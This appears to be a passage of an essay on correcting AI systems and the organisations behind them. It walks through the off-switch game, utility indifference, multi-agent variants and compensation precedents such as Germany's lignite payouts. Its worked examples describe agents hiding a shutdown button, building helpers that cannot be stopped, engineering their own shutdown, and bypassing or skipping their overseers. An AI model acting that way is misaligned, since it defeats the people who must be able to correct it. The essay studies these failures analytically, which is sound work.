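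Voters can also make the opposite mistake and pass a reform that turns out to hurt most of them. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that this mistake is easier to correct, because once the reform is in force, people find out how they have fared and can repeal it. If voters reject a reform, they don't learn how it would have affected them, so the next vote goes the same way. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo.

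They use this to explain why business in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s opposed the opening of trade beforehand and became its firmest defender afterwards. However, authoritarian governments imposed these reforms, so they are poor examples of a society correcting itself. Rodrik reports that the economist Jeffrey Sachs thought reformers in a deep crisis should act without waiting for a consensus, and noted that Poles agreed on many details only after three years of reform. This may get good reforms past a doubtful public, but a government that can ignore the public can impose bad reforms just as easily.

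The economist Ciccone, in a 2004 comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, found that uncertainty doesn't always favour the status quo, even in Fernandez and Rodrik's own model. In that model, workers decide whether to move into the industry that a trade reform favours. After the reform passes, some of them pay to move and then want to keep the reform, including some who would have voted against it if they had known the full cost beforehand. Uncertainty can therefore produce lasting reforms that better-informed voters would have rejected. This criticism doesn't affect the example with 100 voters, which involves only one vote.

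Ciccone's point also applies to AI systems already in use, because people adapt to them. Someone who has retrained to work alongside the benefits system, or a town that has closed its welfare office, has a new reason to keep the system, whatever they would have thought of it beforehand.

*What Drives Opposition to Economic Reforms?* (Potter 2018) looks for the effect of uncertainty in Indian elections. In the 1990s the Indian government sold shares in some state-owned companies but not in others, and at first it was unclear which it would choose. After the programme began, the governing party's vote share fell significantly in constituencies whose company the government left alone and rose in those whose company it partly sold. The sales were only minority stakes and had little effect on jobs or wages, so voters may have been relieved that so little happened. The result supports the idea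 that people fear a reform more than they dislike living with it. But the government chose companies by their finances, so the two groups of constituencies may have differed in other ways.

### Telling the sources of resistance apart

All of these can look the same to the minister, who orders a correction and sees nothing happen. Some signs help to distinguish them.

| Source of resistance | Signs | How to check |
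|---|---|---|
| The AI system | It carries on after a confirmed order, especially when work is unfinished | Send it genuine, signed stop orders at random moments |
| Members protecting a stake | A few identifiable groups object, and those with the most to lose object the hardest | List who gains from the present arrangement and how much money the correction would move |
| Competition | Managers would accept the change if their competitors had to make it too, and organisations that made it alone have shrunk | Compare the growth of organisations that did and didn't make the change |
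| Uncertain voters | People think that most others would gain but expect to lose themselves, and support rises among people who have lived with the change | Ask people both questions, then try the change in one district and ask again |

A check on the AI system should count any work that continues after the order, not only open refusals. In Biyani and colleagues' benchmark tests, most of the models that failed to comply simply went on with the task.

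The other signs can mislead too. A supplier with a comfortable contract may say that competition prevents it from changing, because this sounds better than saying that the contract is profitable. One way to test this is to propose a rule that binds the supplier and its competitors equally. The supplier should welcome the rule if it really fears being undercut, but will probably oppose it if it is protecting its profits.

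A trial in one district can also backfire if it reveals only some of the winners. In the example with 100 voters, if 41 winners are known, the other 59 still expect a small gain, and everyone votes for the proposal. With one more known winner, the other 58 expect a small loss and vote it down. A trial helps more reliably if it lets nearly everyone work out how they would fare.

The remedies designed for a single agent affect how that agent treats a correction, so they don't address the last three rows of the table. Utility indifference and Hudson's method remove an agent's reason to prevent a change of goal, and Thornley's rule removes its interest in running for longer. A signature check lets it confirm who is giving an order. The off-switch game, a model of when a machine should let a human decide, relies on the machine's uncertainty about what people want. Even if the benefits system obeyed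 every order immediately, its supplier would still lobby against the change, companies that check refusals would still lose contracts, and the 51 uncertain voters would still vote no, so the order would never reach the system.

An obedient agent could add to the resistance. The supplier's AI assistant would draft the supplier's letters to members of parliament, because the supplier is its principal and has asked it to. Any remedy that might work has to change the position of the people and organisations involved, for instance by compensating those who would lose or binding every competitor to the same rule. The minister still needs software that stops when she tells it to, because a system that ignored a confirmed order could defeat her even after she had won over everyone else.

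## Working out when it pays to accept correction

Software that stops only because its designers forced it to may look for a way around the order. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed that a machine has its own reason to let a person stop it if it is trying to do what she wants, is unsure what that is, and expects her to decide well.

The model has one machine, one person and one decision. Suppose the office assistant is thinking of cancelling the weekly staff lunch to save money. It can cancel the lunch without asking, drop the idea, or propose it to the manager and do as she decides. Dropping the idea counts as switching itself off and is worth 0. Cancelling the lunch is worth *U*, the value of the change to the manager. She knows how much she would like or regret the change, but she can't write down all her preferences in advance, so the assistant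 has to guess. Because it works for her, it tries to make *U* as high as possible.

Say that *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| | She would welcome it (0.6) | She would regret it (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Drop the idea | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, and do as she decides | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Asking beats acting by 4, because in four cases out of ten it saves her a loss of 10.

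The result doesn't depend on these numbers. If the manager approves exactly the proposals that are good for her, asking yields whichever is larger, *U* or 0, which mathematicians write as max(*U*, 0). This amount is never less than *U* and never less than 0. Its average therefore can't be less than the average of *U*, which is what acting is worth, or less than 0, which is what dropping the idea is worth. With E for the average, or expected value,

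E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Asking is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. For the same reason, free information can't make a careful decision-maker worse off on average.

The gain from asking first can be tiny, though. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes an assistant that is considering booking an expensive hotel and believes the benefit to its user is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5.

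Unlike a machine designed for utility indifference, the machine in the off-switch game prefers to leave the person in charge, because it can learn about *U* from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this preference disappears if her decision is unrelated to *U*.

All of this assumes a machine that weighs expected values. Neth grants this for the sake of argument, but notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to it. The game therefore doesn't explain why current models usually stop when told to, but it describes a reason to stop that designers might be able to give future models.

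### Correctors who make mistakes

Managers sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose that this one errs at rate *e*, whether the change is good or bad for her. She then approves a good change with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so asking her is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

Acting without her is worth 2, so asking is better only while *e* is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the assistant's own plan is bad. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the assistant should ask only if the manager is less likely to be wrong than it is. An assistant that was 95 percent sure of its plan would have no reason to consult a manager who errs one time in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

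A more confident machine therefore has less reason to defer. In the hotel example, Neth also considers an assistant that sometimes mishears the answer. If it mishears one answer in fifty, asking is worth about 39.7, and the assistant does better by booking the room without asking. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives an exact boundary for the version of the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied most closely. In that version, the machine's estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the person errs mainly when little is at stake. The machine prefers asking as long as μ lies within σ²/2β of zero, where β measures how erratic the person is. A machine that is half as uncertain will stop asking at a quarter of the expected benefit.

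Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers can't just make it doubt everything. An overconfident machine is hard to correct, and an underconfident one gets little done. A machine may also not know that its reward function could be wrong, as in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017). The machine there has a 10 percent chance of a sign error that makes it mistake some bad outcomes for good ones. In one of Carey's games, the person should therefore expect to lose whatever she does.

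Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that human error follows a bell curve and allowed any pattern. The machine's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the act is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and how often the person decides correctly in each case. The last two need to be separate because correctors often err in one direction. Suppose the manager is busy and approves every good proposal, but also nine out of ten bad ones. Asking her is worth 6 − 0.4 × 10 × 0.9 = 2.4, so the assistant still asks. The assistant looks perfectly corrigible, even though she stops only one bad plan in ten. The welfare agency's caseworkers could be in her position if they tend to accept whatever the system recommends.

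*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that small changes to three assumptions can stop a machine from deferring: that the game is played once, that the person is rational, and that asking her loses nothing. In practice, asking takes time. In the lunch example, asking a perfect manager gains 4, so the assistant wouldn't ask if interrupting her lost more than 4.

Finally, the manager may not be the assistant's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and only then decide. If the assistant could tell from the manager's old messages whether she would miss the lunch, it could get the full 6 without asking, whereas asking her would get it only 5 if she errs one time in ten. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human overrides, therefore treats deference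 as dependent on both where the machine gets its information and how well it judges its own uncertainty. A machine that learns from people will ask them less as it learns more, even when what it has learned is wrong and someone needs to correct it.

By extension, an election is one of the few ways to find out whether a government's model of public opinion is right. A government could argue that its model is good enough that it would learn nothing new from an election, but that argument assumes the model is right.

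### When the machine knows something its corrector doesn't

Unlike the manager in the lunch example, whoever corrects an AI system usually doesn't know everything that matters. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the example of a software agent that has read a whole codebase and so knows of possible failures that its supervisor can't see.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't. In their example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant doesn't, but it knows whether the code it has obtained was written for the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running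 it is worth the following to both of them:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the request. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. Over all four combinations, the average is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the user gives the same answers as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. This is the best the two can do, and it means the assistant bypasses her half the time, although they want the same thing and she never makes a mistake.

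Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can safely decide alone. The original game is a special case, in which the person knows everything the machine knows as well as her own wishes. The machine would therefore have a reason to ask her again if it could tell her everything it knew. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, she would run it only when it matched her system. The average would be 2, and the assistant would never need to bypass her.

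Partial improvements can have the opposite effect. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, when the user knows only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always asks before running code. When she knows the whole number, they do best if the assistant runs one type of code without asking. Their average gain rises from 1 to 1.33, but she makes fewer of the decisions. Letting the assistant send short messages can also make it ask less, even though the messages let it share what it knows.

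This affects how the minister should interpret the benefits system's behaviour. The system has learned the patterns in millions of claims, while she knows what the government is trying to achieve. Even if it fully shared her aims, it might serve them better by settling some matters without her. Garber and colleagues warn, however, that the payoffs in such a model may not capture everything people care about. For instance, the minister may value being able to discover later that the system was wrong, but a payoff that counts only today's claims leaves that out.

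### Several machines and one overseer

Adding a second AI agent can also remove an agent's reason to ask a human. Agrawal and colleagues describe a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by its own AI agent, and one marketing manager who can stop either. Both agents want the firm to make money, but each expects its own campaign to make a profit and the other's to lose money. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40 percent of a shared budget and the second gets 60 percent. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses wrongly.

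If the second campaign is certain not to run, the first agent expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching its campaign, so it asks. If the second agent is also asking, the first expects 0.39 from asking and 0.41 from launching. It launches because the manager, if asked, might run only the other campaign. The second agent then expects 0.03 from asking and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Either agent would have asked the manager if it had been alone, but together they both launch without asking.

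The margins in this example are narrow, but Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining the two payoffs. The failure doesn't occur when the value of both acts together is the sum of their separate values.

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, studied how the quality of supervision affects two agents. In one of their games, an agent defends against an adversary and may ask a person for advice. It gains nothing by asking someone who chooses at random, and it never asks someone who wants it to lose. In another, two agents are unsure whether their interests conflict. Over part of the range of supervisor rationality, they become more willing to act under supervision as the supervisor becomes less rational. So if an organisation's agents start consulting people more often, this doesn't show that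 the people have become better at correcting them.

### Many correctors

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that, at the extreme, the person and the machine in their model could stand for the human race and all AI systems. But they leave adding even a second person to future work, and Agrawal and colleagues also leave the case of several principals to future work. What follows is therefore an inference from their models.

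Suppose the welfare agency's system proposes to close the local offices and handle all claims online. As with the lunch, the change is worth +10 to the public with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. A panel of three decides by majority, and each member errs at a rate of 0.3. If they err independently, all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027 and exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, so the majority is wrong with probability 0.216. Deferring to the panel is worth 6 − 2.16 = 3.84, while deferring to any one member is worth 3. With eleven independent members, the error rate falls to about 0.078. If each of the three erred at a rate of 0.42, the system would do better to ignore any one of them, but it would still do better to defer to the majority, which would err at a rate of 0.38, just below the threshold of 0.4.

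If all three rely on the same briefing, and it is wrong with probability 0.3, they are right or wrong together, and three votes are no more accurate than one. In practice, members might follow the briefing on half of all questions and judge the rest independently. The majority's error rate would then be 0.258. A larger panel would do better, but its error rate could never fall below 0.15, because it would still repeat the briefing half the time. At that point, a second source of information would reduce errors more than a hundred extra members would. Voting also increases errors if the members are usually wrong, as they might be after the system has shaped their opinions. If each erred at a rate of 0.6, the majority would err at about 0.65.

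The shared source might be the system itself. Suppose it drafts the briefing, and the panel then approves everything it proposes. Deferring is then worth 2, the same as acting without the panel. The system loses nothing by asking, so it may keep submitting every proposal, and nobody could tell from its good behaviour that the panel had stopped correcting anything.

A panel that tries to judge the public interest has a question with a right answer. But voters may each judge their own interest instead, and then the collective has no single *U*. If 40 residents would gain 10 each from the online system and 60 would lose 4 each, the total gain is 400 − 240 = 160, but the residents vote against the plan by 60 to 40. None of them has made a mistake, yet a machine designed to maximise the total would treat the vote as an error. If it expected enough such errors, it would do better to avoid holding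 votes. In the off-switch game, a machine obeys its corrector because she is a good source of information about the goal. People who want a majority's decision to bind the system even when it lowers the total need to build that into the system's goal, because the game gives the machine no other reason to obey.

### Actors that do not share the aim

So far, every actor has wanted the best outcome for the people it answers to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this assumption to distinguish their machine from an employee, whose interests may differ from the company's. Many members of a collective are more like the employee.

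Suppose the company that supplies the benefits system earns 10 if the local offices close, whether or not the closure is good for the public. It gets the full 10 if it acts without approval. If it asks a perfect corrector, she approves only the good plans, so it expects 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking loses it 4 on average, so it will ask only if it expects a penalty of more than 4 for acting without approval.

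The well-meaning assistant gained the same 4 by asking about the lunch. Both figures come from the four cases in ten in which the corrector says no. Her refusal saves the assistant's manager a loss of 10 but deprives the company of a gain of 10. Greater uncertainty therefore increases both the assistant's gain and the company's loss. If the plan were as likely to be bad as good, the assistant would gain 5 by asking and the company would lose 5.

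The company's decision depends on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. If regulators catch one unapproved closure in five, the fine must be more than 20 to make asking worthwhile, and if they catch one in fifty, it must be more than 200. Mistakes by the corrector raise the required penalty a little. If she errs at a rate of 0.3, she approves 54 percent of plans, so the company expects 5.4 from asking and needs an expected penalty of more than 4.6. The required penalty would rise again if rivals that don't ask could win contracts while the company waited for an answer.

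The government could instead make the company pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the company pays 20 whenever a closure turns out badly for the public, whether or not the closure was approved. It then gains 10 from a good closure and loses 10 from a bad one, exactly as the public does.

| | Acts without asking | Asks a perfect corrector | Asks one who errs at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that wants what people want | 2 | 6 | 3 |
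| Company that earns 10 if the act goes ahead | 10 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Same company, expected penalty of 5 for not asking | 5 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Same company, liable for 20 if the act does harm | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The penalty leads the company to ask both a perfect corrector and one with an error rate of 0.3, but the company still hopes for a yes whether or not its plan is harmful, so it has reason to present the plan in the best light. Liability gives it a reason to want the right answer, but only if someone can trace the harm to the company and make it pay. If the company expected to escape payment half the time, its expected cost from a harmful closure would be 10. The company would then be indifferent between acting without asking and asking a perfect corrector, and it would bypass one who made mistakes.

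Most organisations care somewhat about the people they serve. Suppose the company gives weight *w* to the public's gain or loss and 1 − *w* to its own income. Acting is then worth 10 − 8*w* to the company and asking a perfect corrector is worth 6, so it asks only when *w* is above 0.5. If the corrector has an error rate of 0.3, *w* has to be above about 0.82.

Only the argument about information therefore carries over to a collective. It applies to members that mostly want what their correctors want, provided that the correctors have better judgment and the members have no better source to consult. A public agency with a strong sense of its mission might qualify. Uncertainty about what people want won't make an actor defer if it doesn't care what they want. If a company doesn't care, the minister has to work out how much it earns by going ahead and how often anyone would catch it, and set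 the penalty accordingly.

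## Paying those who lose from a correction

A penalty makes it expensive to bypass a correction. The minister could instead pay the company what it would lose by accepting the correction. Utility indifference applies this idea to a single agent, whose designers arrange for it to expect the same value whether or not it is shut down. Governments do something similar when they compensate people whom a reform harms. Neither literature cites the other, so the comparison here is an inference.

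### The correcting term

Stuart Armstrong made the first proposal of this kind. "Corrigibility", a 2015 paper he wrote with Nate Soares and two others, then analysed a version of it in a three-step model. The agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers give the agent a normal goal, scored by *N*, and a shutdown goal, scored by *S*, which rewards stopping safely.

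Simply switching goals when someone presses the button doesn't work. If the office assistant expects a score of 100 from running and 20 from stopping, it has a reason to keep the manager away from the button. If stopping scored higher, it would have a reason to get the button pressed, and might do damage on purpose to provoke her. The designers can't fix the problem by permanently raising the score for stopping to 100, because the score the assistant expects from running changes. If it later expected 300, it would resist again.

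Soares and colleagues therefore add a correcting term, which depends on the agent's first action, *a*:

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | not pressed, *a*] − E[*S* | pressed, *a*]

Here E[*N* | not pressed, *a*] is the score the agent expects on its normal goal if it takes action *a* and nobody presses the button. E[*S* | pressed, *a*] is the score it expects on the shutdown goal if somebody does. When the button is pressed, the agent receives *S* + *f*(*a*) instead of *S*. For the assistant, *f*(*a*) is 100 − 20 = 80, so it expects 20 + 80 = 100 from stopping, the same as from running.

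Suppose the manager is as likely to press the button as not, and the assistant could hide the button but would lose 10 units of utility by doing so. Without the term, leaving the button alone gives the assistant an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 and hiding it gives 90, so the assistant hides it. With the term, leaving it alone gives 100, which is more than the 90 from hiding it. Once the manager has pressed the button, the assistant can no longer change the term, so it does best by stopping properly.

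Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't give up anything, however small, just to make a button press more or less likely. Until someone presses the button, it behaves exactly like an agent that is certain nobody will, which also explains the design's failures.

### An agent that doesn't care whether it can be stopped

Suppose the assistant is writing a helper program to chase unpaid bills. It can build in a way to stop the helper, or leave this out to save a little time. If it leaves this out and the manager presses the button, the helper will keep sending letters, which scores −1,000 under the shutdown goal.

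| | Helper that stops | Helper that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score if nobody presses | 100 | 101 |
| Expected score for stopping, before the term | 20 | −1,000 |
| Correcting term | 80 | 1,101 |
| Expected score for stopping, with the term | 100 | 101 |

The assistant builds the helper that doesn't stop, because the formula subtracts the score for stopping, so the assistant receives more the worse a shutdown would go. By the same reasoning, it leaves a broken pause button unrepaired if repairing it would lower its score at all. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, traces a similar flaw in Armstrong's first proposal to the minus sign, and concludes that an agent able to rewrite itself would not keep its shutdown function.

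According to Soares and colleagues, a later version by Armstrong avoids this failure but still leads agents to take bad gambles. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* includes an extension meant to pass corrigibility on to new agents. Soares and colleagues also ask how much effort an agent should put into staying stoppable, since an agent told to put this above everything else might keep checking its off switch forever.

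The agent can also exploit the term. In an example from the 2015 paper, an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. But it could build an arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the term raises the score for stopping to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change how the coin lands. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

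### Germany's payments for closing lignite plants

Germany paid companies to close power plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal that supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity in 2022. A government-appointed commission proposed in January 2019 that Germany end coal power by 2038, and in 2020 parliament passed a law requiring this. The government had considered ordering the closures without compensation but decided that this would interfere too much with property rights.

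In February 2021 the German government signed a contract with the two main operators, RWE in the Rhineland and LEAG in the eastern region of Lusatia. The companies accepted closure dates in return for compensation and, according to the government's 2020 cabinet paper, gave up the right to sue. The payments needed approval from the European Commission, the EU's executive, which reviews state subsidies to companies. Its *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023) approved RWE's terms, and Clean Energy Wire's *EU clears €1.75 billion in compensation for early coal plant closures* reports the approval of LEAG's.

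| | RWE | LEAG |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | €2.6 billion | Up to €1.75 billion |
| Payments | Four yearly instalments of €173 million for 2020–2023 and six of €318 million for 2024–2029 | Several instalments, the first due at the end of 2025 |
| Closures | 2020 to 2030, with one further unit kept in reserve until 2033 | 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2038 |
| Approval | 11 December 2023 | 18 November 2025 |

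RWE closed six units between the end of 2020 and the end of 2022, before it had received any of the money. In October 2022 it also agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038 without extra payment. The government reasoned that RWE would recover part of the loss by running two older units for 15 more months while electricity prices were high. These closures don't show how much the compensation mattered, because the law would have required most of them anyway.

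The contract also bound only the companies that signed it. Alliance Sud's *Gefährlicher Präzedenzfall* describes how the Swiss utility Azienda Elettrica Ticinese brought a claim against Germany over the coal exit in October 2023. It used the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign investors take governments to arbitration. PowerShift (2022), a critic of the deal, argues that the government negotiated the contract to avoid such disputes with RWE and LEAG, and that this gave the two companies enormous bargaining power.

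### Estimating what the companies would lose

An agent with a correcting term calculates its own loss, so it has nobody to deceive about it. The German government, by contrast, had to estimate losses that the companies understood better than it did, and the companies stood to gain from an overestimate.

The European Commission's *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021), which opened the investigation, reports that the government first estimated RWE's lost profits at €1.525 billion and its compensation at €1.337 billion, after discounting future sums. But much of the loss came from four units that the government assumed could have run until as late as 2061. Without them, the estimated loss was €0.64 billion, less than half the compensation. The Commission doubted that the plants would have run that long.

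For LEAG, the government estimated a loss of €1.291 billion, assuming the company would have expanded into two mining areas for which it had no permits. In one scenario without the expansion, based on a previous owner's plans, the loss was €0.371 billion and the compensation was worth €0.565 billion. The consultants who estimated the extra cost of restoring the mines had to rely on public information and acknowledged that the operators knew more.

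In December 2022 the government presented a new calculation for RWE that counted lost profits only until the end of 2026 and used market prices for electricity and carbon emissions. Electricity had become far more expensive, and the estimated loss rose to €2.2 billion, while the compensation was then valued at €1.7 billion. RWE's loss exceeded the compensation in both calculations, but in the first this was only because the four units with the longest assumed lifetimes were included.

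Governments can limit how much companies overstate their losses. LEAG's approved terms cover some fixed costs, but an approved formula determines its compensation for lost profits. For hard coal, Germany held yearly auctions in which operators bid for payment to close, and it planned to order closures without compensation from 2027. An operator that asked for too much risked losing to a lower bid and later having to close without compensation. The government decided against auctions for lignite because RWE and LEAG together had about 90 percent of the capacity, and because each plant depended on nearby mines.

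### Britain's payment to slave owners

*1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (Baker, 2024) describes compensation paid to people who had been doing a grave wrong. The Act promised £20 million, equal to 40 percent of government spending that year, to slave owners in the British West Indies, while the people they had enslaved received nothing.

The Act didn't free most of them at once, either. It freed children under six but forced adults to work unpaid for their former owners as "apprentices" for up to six years. Apprenticeship ended on 1 August 1838. Baker describes both the money and the delay as attempts to appease the pro-slavery lobby, so the enslaved had to work unpaid to help secure their owners' consent.

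Parliament may not have needed to buy that consent. An uprising of around 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica had strengthened calls for immediate emancipation, and in 1832 voters elected more than 200 members who had pledged to support it. Viscount Howick, a junior minister, dismissed the owners' claims and drew up his own plan, but he resigned in 1833 when a new colonial secretary took over. We can't know whether his plan would have passed. The best argument for paying is that each year of dispute would have kept hundreds of thousands of people enslaved. Even so, a government that could pay the owners £20 million could also have paid something to the people they had exploited.

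Compensation uses money that could have gone to the victims. It can also imply that the recipients had a right to what they are giving up. According to The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims*, the Act offered "reasonable Compensation" to those "hitherto entitled to the Services of such Slaves". An agent's correcting term raises neither problem, because it is only a number in the agent's goal and takes nothing from anyone.

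### What compensation can and can't remove

Like the correcting term, compensation removes one motive to resist. If a company loses 80 from a correction and receives 80, it no longer has a financial reason to lobby against it. Compensation can also reassure uncertain voters. In the earlier example with 100 voters, 51 would gain 5 each from a new benefits system and 49 would lose 1 each, but the proposal failed because 51 voters didn't know which group they were in. Suppose the winners promise to cover the losses, at a cost of 49 / 51 ≈ 0.96 each. Each uncertain voter then expects

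(2 × 4.04 + 49 × 0) / 51 ≈ 0.16,

and everyone votes for the proposal.

This works only if voters believe the promise, because the 51 winners are a majority and could refuse to pay after the vote. Germany made its promise harder to break by putting it in a contract that parliament approved. An agent needs no assurance of payment because its designers build the correcting term into its goal.

Compensation can also lead a company to act as if no correction will come, the same flaw that makes an agent act as if nobody will press its button. Suppose the benefits supplier could extend its system to disability claims at a cost of 100. The extension would earn 160 without a correction and 40 if parliament ordered one, which the company thinks is 70 percent likely. Without compensation, the company expects to earn 0.3 × 160 + 0.7 × 40 = 76, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't build the extension.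 With full compensation, it expects 160 either way and builds the extension, although a correction would probably follow.

Critics of the German payments raised a related objection, telling the European Commission that most lignite plants were unprofitable and would have closed sooner without the prospect of compensation. Germany's law let operators close early without losing any of their payment. This removed the reason to wait once the terms were settled, but not the reason to hold out for a deal beforehand. A cut-off date would help with new investment. If the minister announced early that she would compensate only for systems already in use, the supplier would bear the risk of the extension.

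An owner may want a correction if the payment depends on forecasts. A company whose system was forecast to earn 100 but is earning 30 would be better off if it were ordered to shut the system down and paid the 100. It would have the same incentive as the agent that arranges its own shutdown after tails. Basing compensation on recent audited earnings instead of forecasts would weaken this incentive.

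Competition is another difficulty, because paying individual companies achieves little without a rule for the rest of the market. If the minister pays one of the companies that decide benefit claims without human checks to leave the market, the others take over its contracts and go on refusing the same claims. If she pays one company to hire checkers, she has to keep paying until its competitors hire them too. In Germany, closing lignite plants raised electricity prices by an estimated 3.2 percent in 2026, which helped the remaining plants. The closures also left unused emission allowances that other polluters could have bought, so the law provided for Germany to cancel a corresponding number.

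### When to pay

Paying those who lose from a correction is most useful when a few identifiable people or companies can delay it, their losses are limited, and an outsider can verify those losses. Suppose the supplier's contract has three years left and earns it a profit of 10 million a year, so the correction would cost it 30 million. If the wrongful refusals cost claimants 50 million a year and the supplier could delay the correction for a year in court, paying the supplier 30 million would cost less than the delay. If the supplier could delay it for only three months, claimants would lose 12.5 million, and the minister should let the supplier sue.

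This calculation ignores the payment's effect on other suppliers. If they learn that threatening a lawsuit earns them money, more of them will do it. It also ignores whether the supplier deserves to be paid. A company that installed a lawful system in good faith deserves payment more than one that hid its errors, and the claimants whom the system wrongly refused deserve it more than either. They should get their money back first. If the minister can't afford to pay both, she should pay the claimants and enforce the correction against the supplier.

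Permanent compensation can undo a correction. If a correction moves 50 million a year from a supplier and the treasury to claimants, and the claimants then have to pay the losers 50 million a year, the claimants are back where they started. Compensation should therefore last for a limited period, such as the rest of a contract.

A payment can come with conditions, unlike the correcting term. The German contract required the companies to spend their compensation on restoring their mines. The minister could likewise hold back the last instalment until the supplier had handed over its records and the agency's own caseworkers could decide claims without the supplier.

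## Checking whether correctable parts make a correctable whole

Suppose every AI system in the country, including the minister's, stops or changes course when its owner tells it to. People might still be unable to correct what the systems do together, because each owner can stop or change only their own systems.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who haven't agreed to them.

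In one of their examples, a man called Mark develops a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network, and political polarisation rises. In one version, Mark is dismayed, and the failure is one of direct alignment because he gave the model too narrow a goal. In the other, he finds out and changes nothing, so the model is doing what he wants and the failure is social. The model behaves the same way in both versions, but an off switch helps only if Mark wants to press it.

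Social alignment also requires society to have some shared preferences, and larger groups agree on less. Because people seldom rank all the options in the same order, Korinek and Balwit count a system as socially aligned if its choices don't contradict the rankings on which people broadly agree. A system can harm somebody and still be socially aligned. When a corporation's AI takes customers from a rival, the rival loses, but society generally accepts this if consumers benefit and the corporation obeys the law.

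### Ten firms with working off switches

Suppose ten building firms need permits from the same planning office, and each has an AI system that files applications, appeals and objections day and night. Each system gains its firm extra permits worth 4 units, but its paperwork slows the office down, and the delay loses each of the ten firms 1 unit. Großmann notes that AI can make filings so easy to produce that they overwhelm institutions built for the volume people can write.

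| Firms running | Each firm that runs | Each firm that has stopped | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −6 |
| 5 | −1 | −5 | −30 |
| 9 | −5 | −9 | −54 |
| 10 | −6 | – | −60 |

A firm that runs its system earns 4 and adds 1 to its own costs, so it gains 3 whatever the others do. So all ten run their systems and each ends up with −6, although each would have 0 if all of them stopped.

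Every owner has an off switch, and every system obeys it immediately. But if one owner presses hers while the others keep running their systems, she falls from −6 to −9 and the other nine each rise to −5. Economists call this a many-player prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when every machine obeys and no person is mistaken. In the off-switch game, a machine has reason to defer to an owner who knows what is good for her, and these ten owners do know. Dable-Heath and colleagues call a two-agent game corrigible if its only stable outcome is that both agents accept human supervision. These firms would meet an equivalent standard for ten agents.

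If as few as five owners agreed to stop running their systems, each of them would get −5 instead of −6. But the five firms outside the agreement would get −1 each, so every firm would rather be outside. Even if all ten signed, a firm that left would get 3 instead of 0, provided the others kept their word. The others could threaten to restart their systems if anyone left, but carrying out that threat would take them from −1 to −6, so a firm thinking of leaving has little reason to believe it.

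### A charge, and who could levy it

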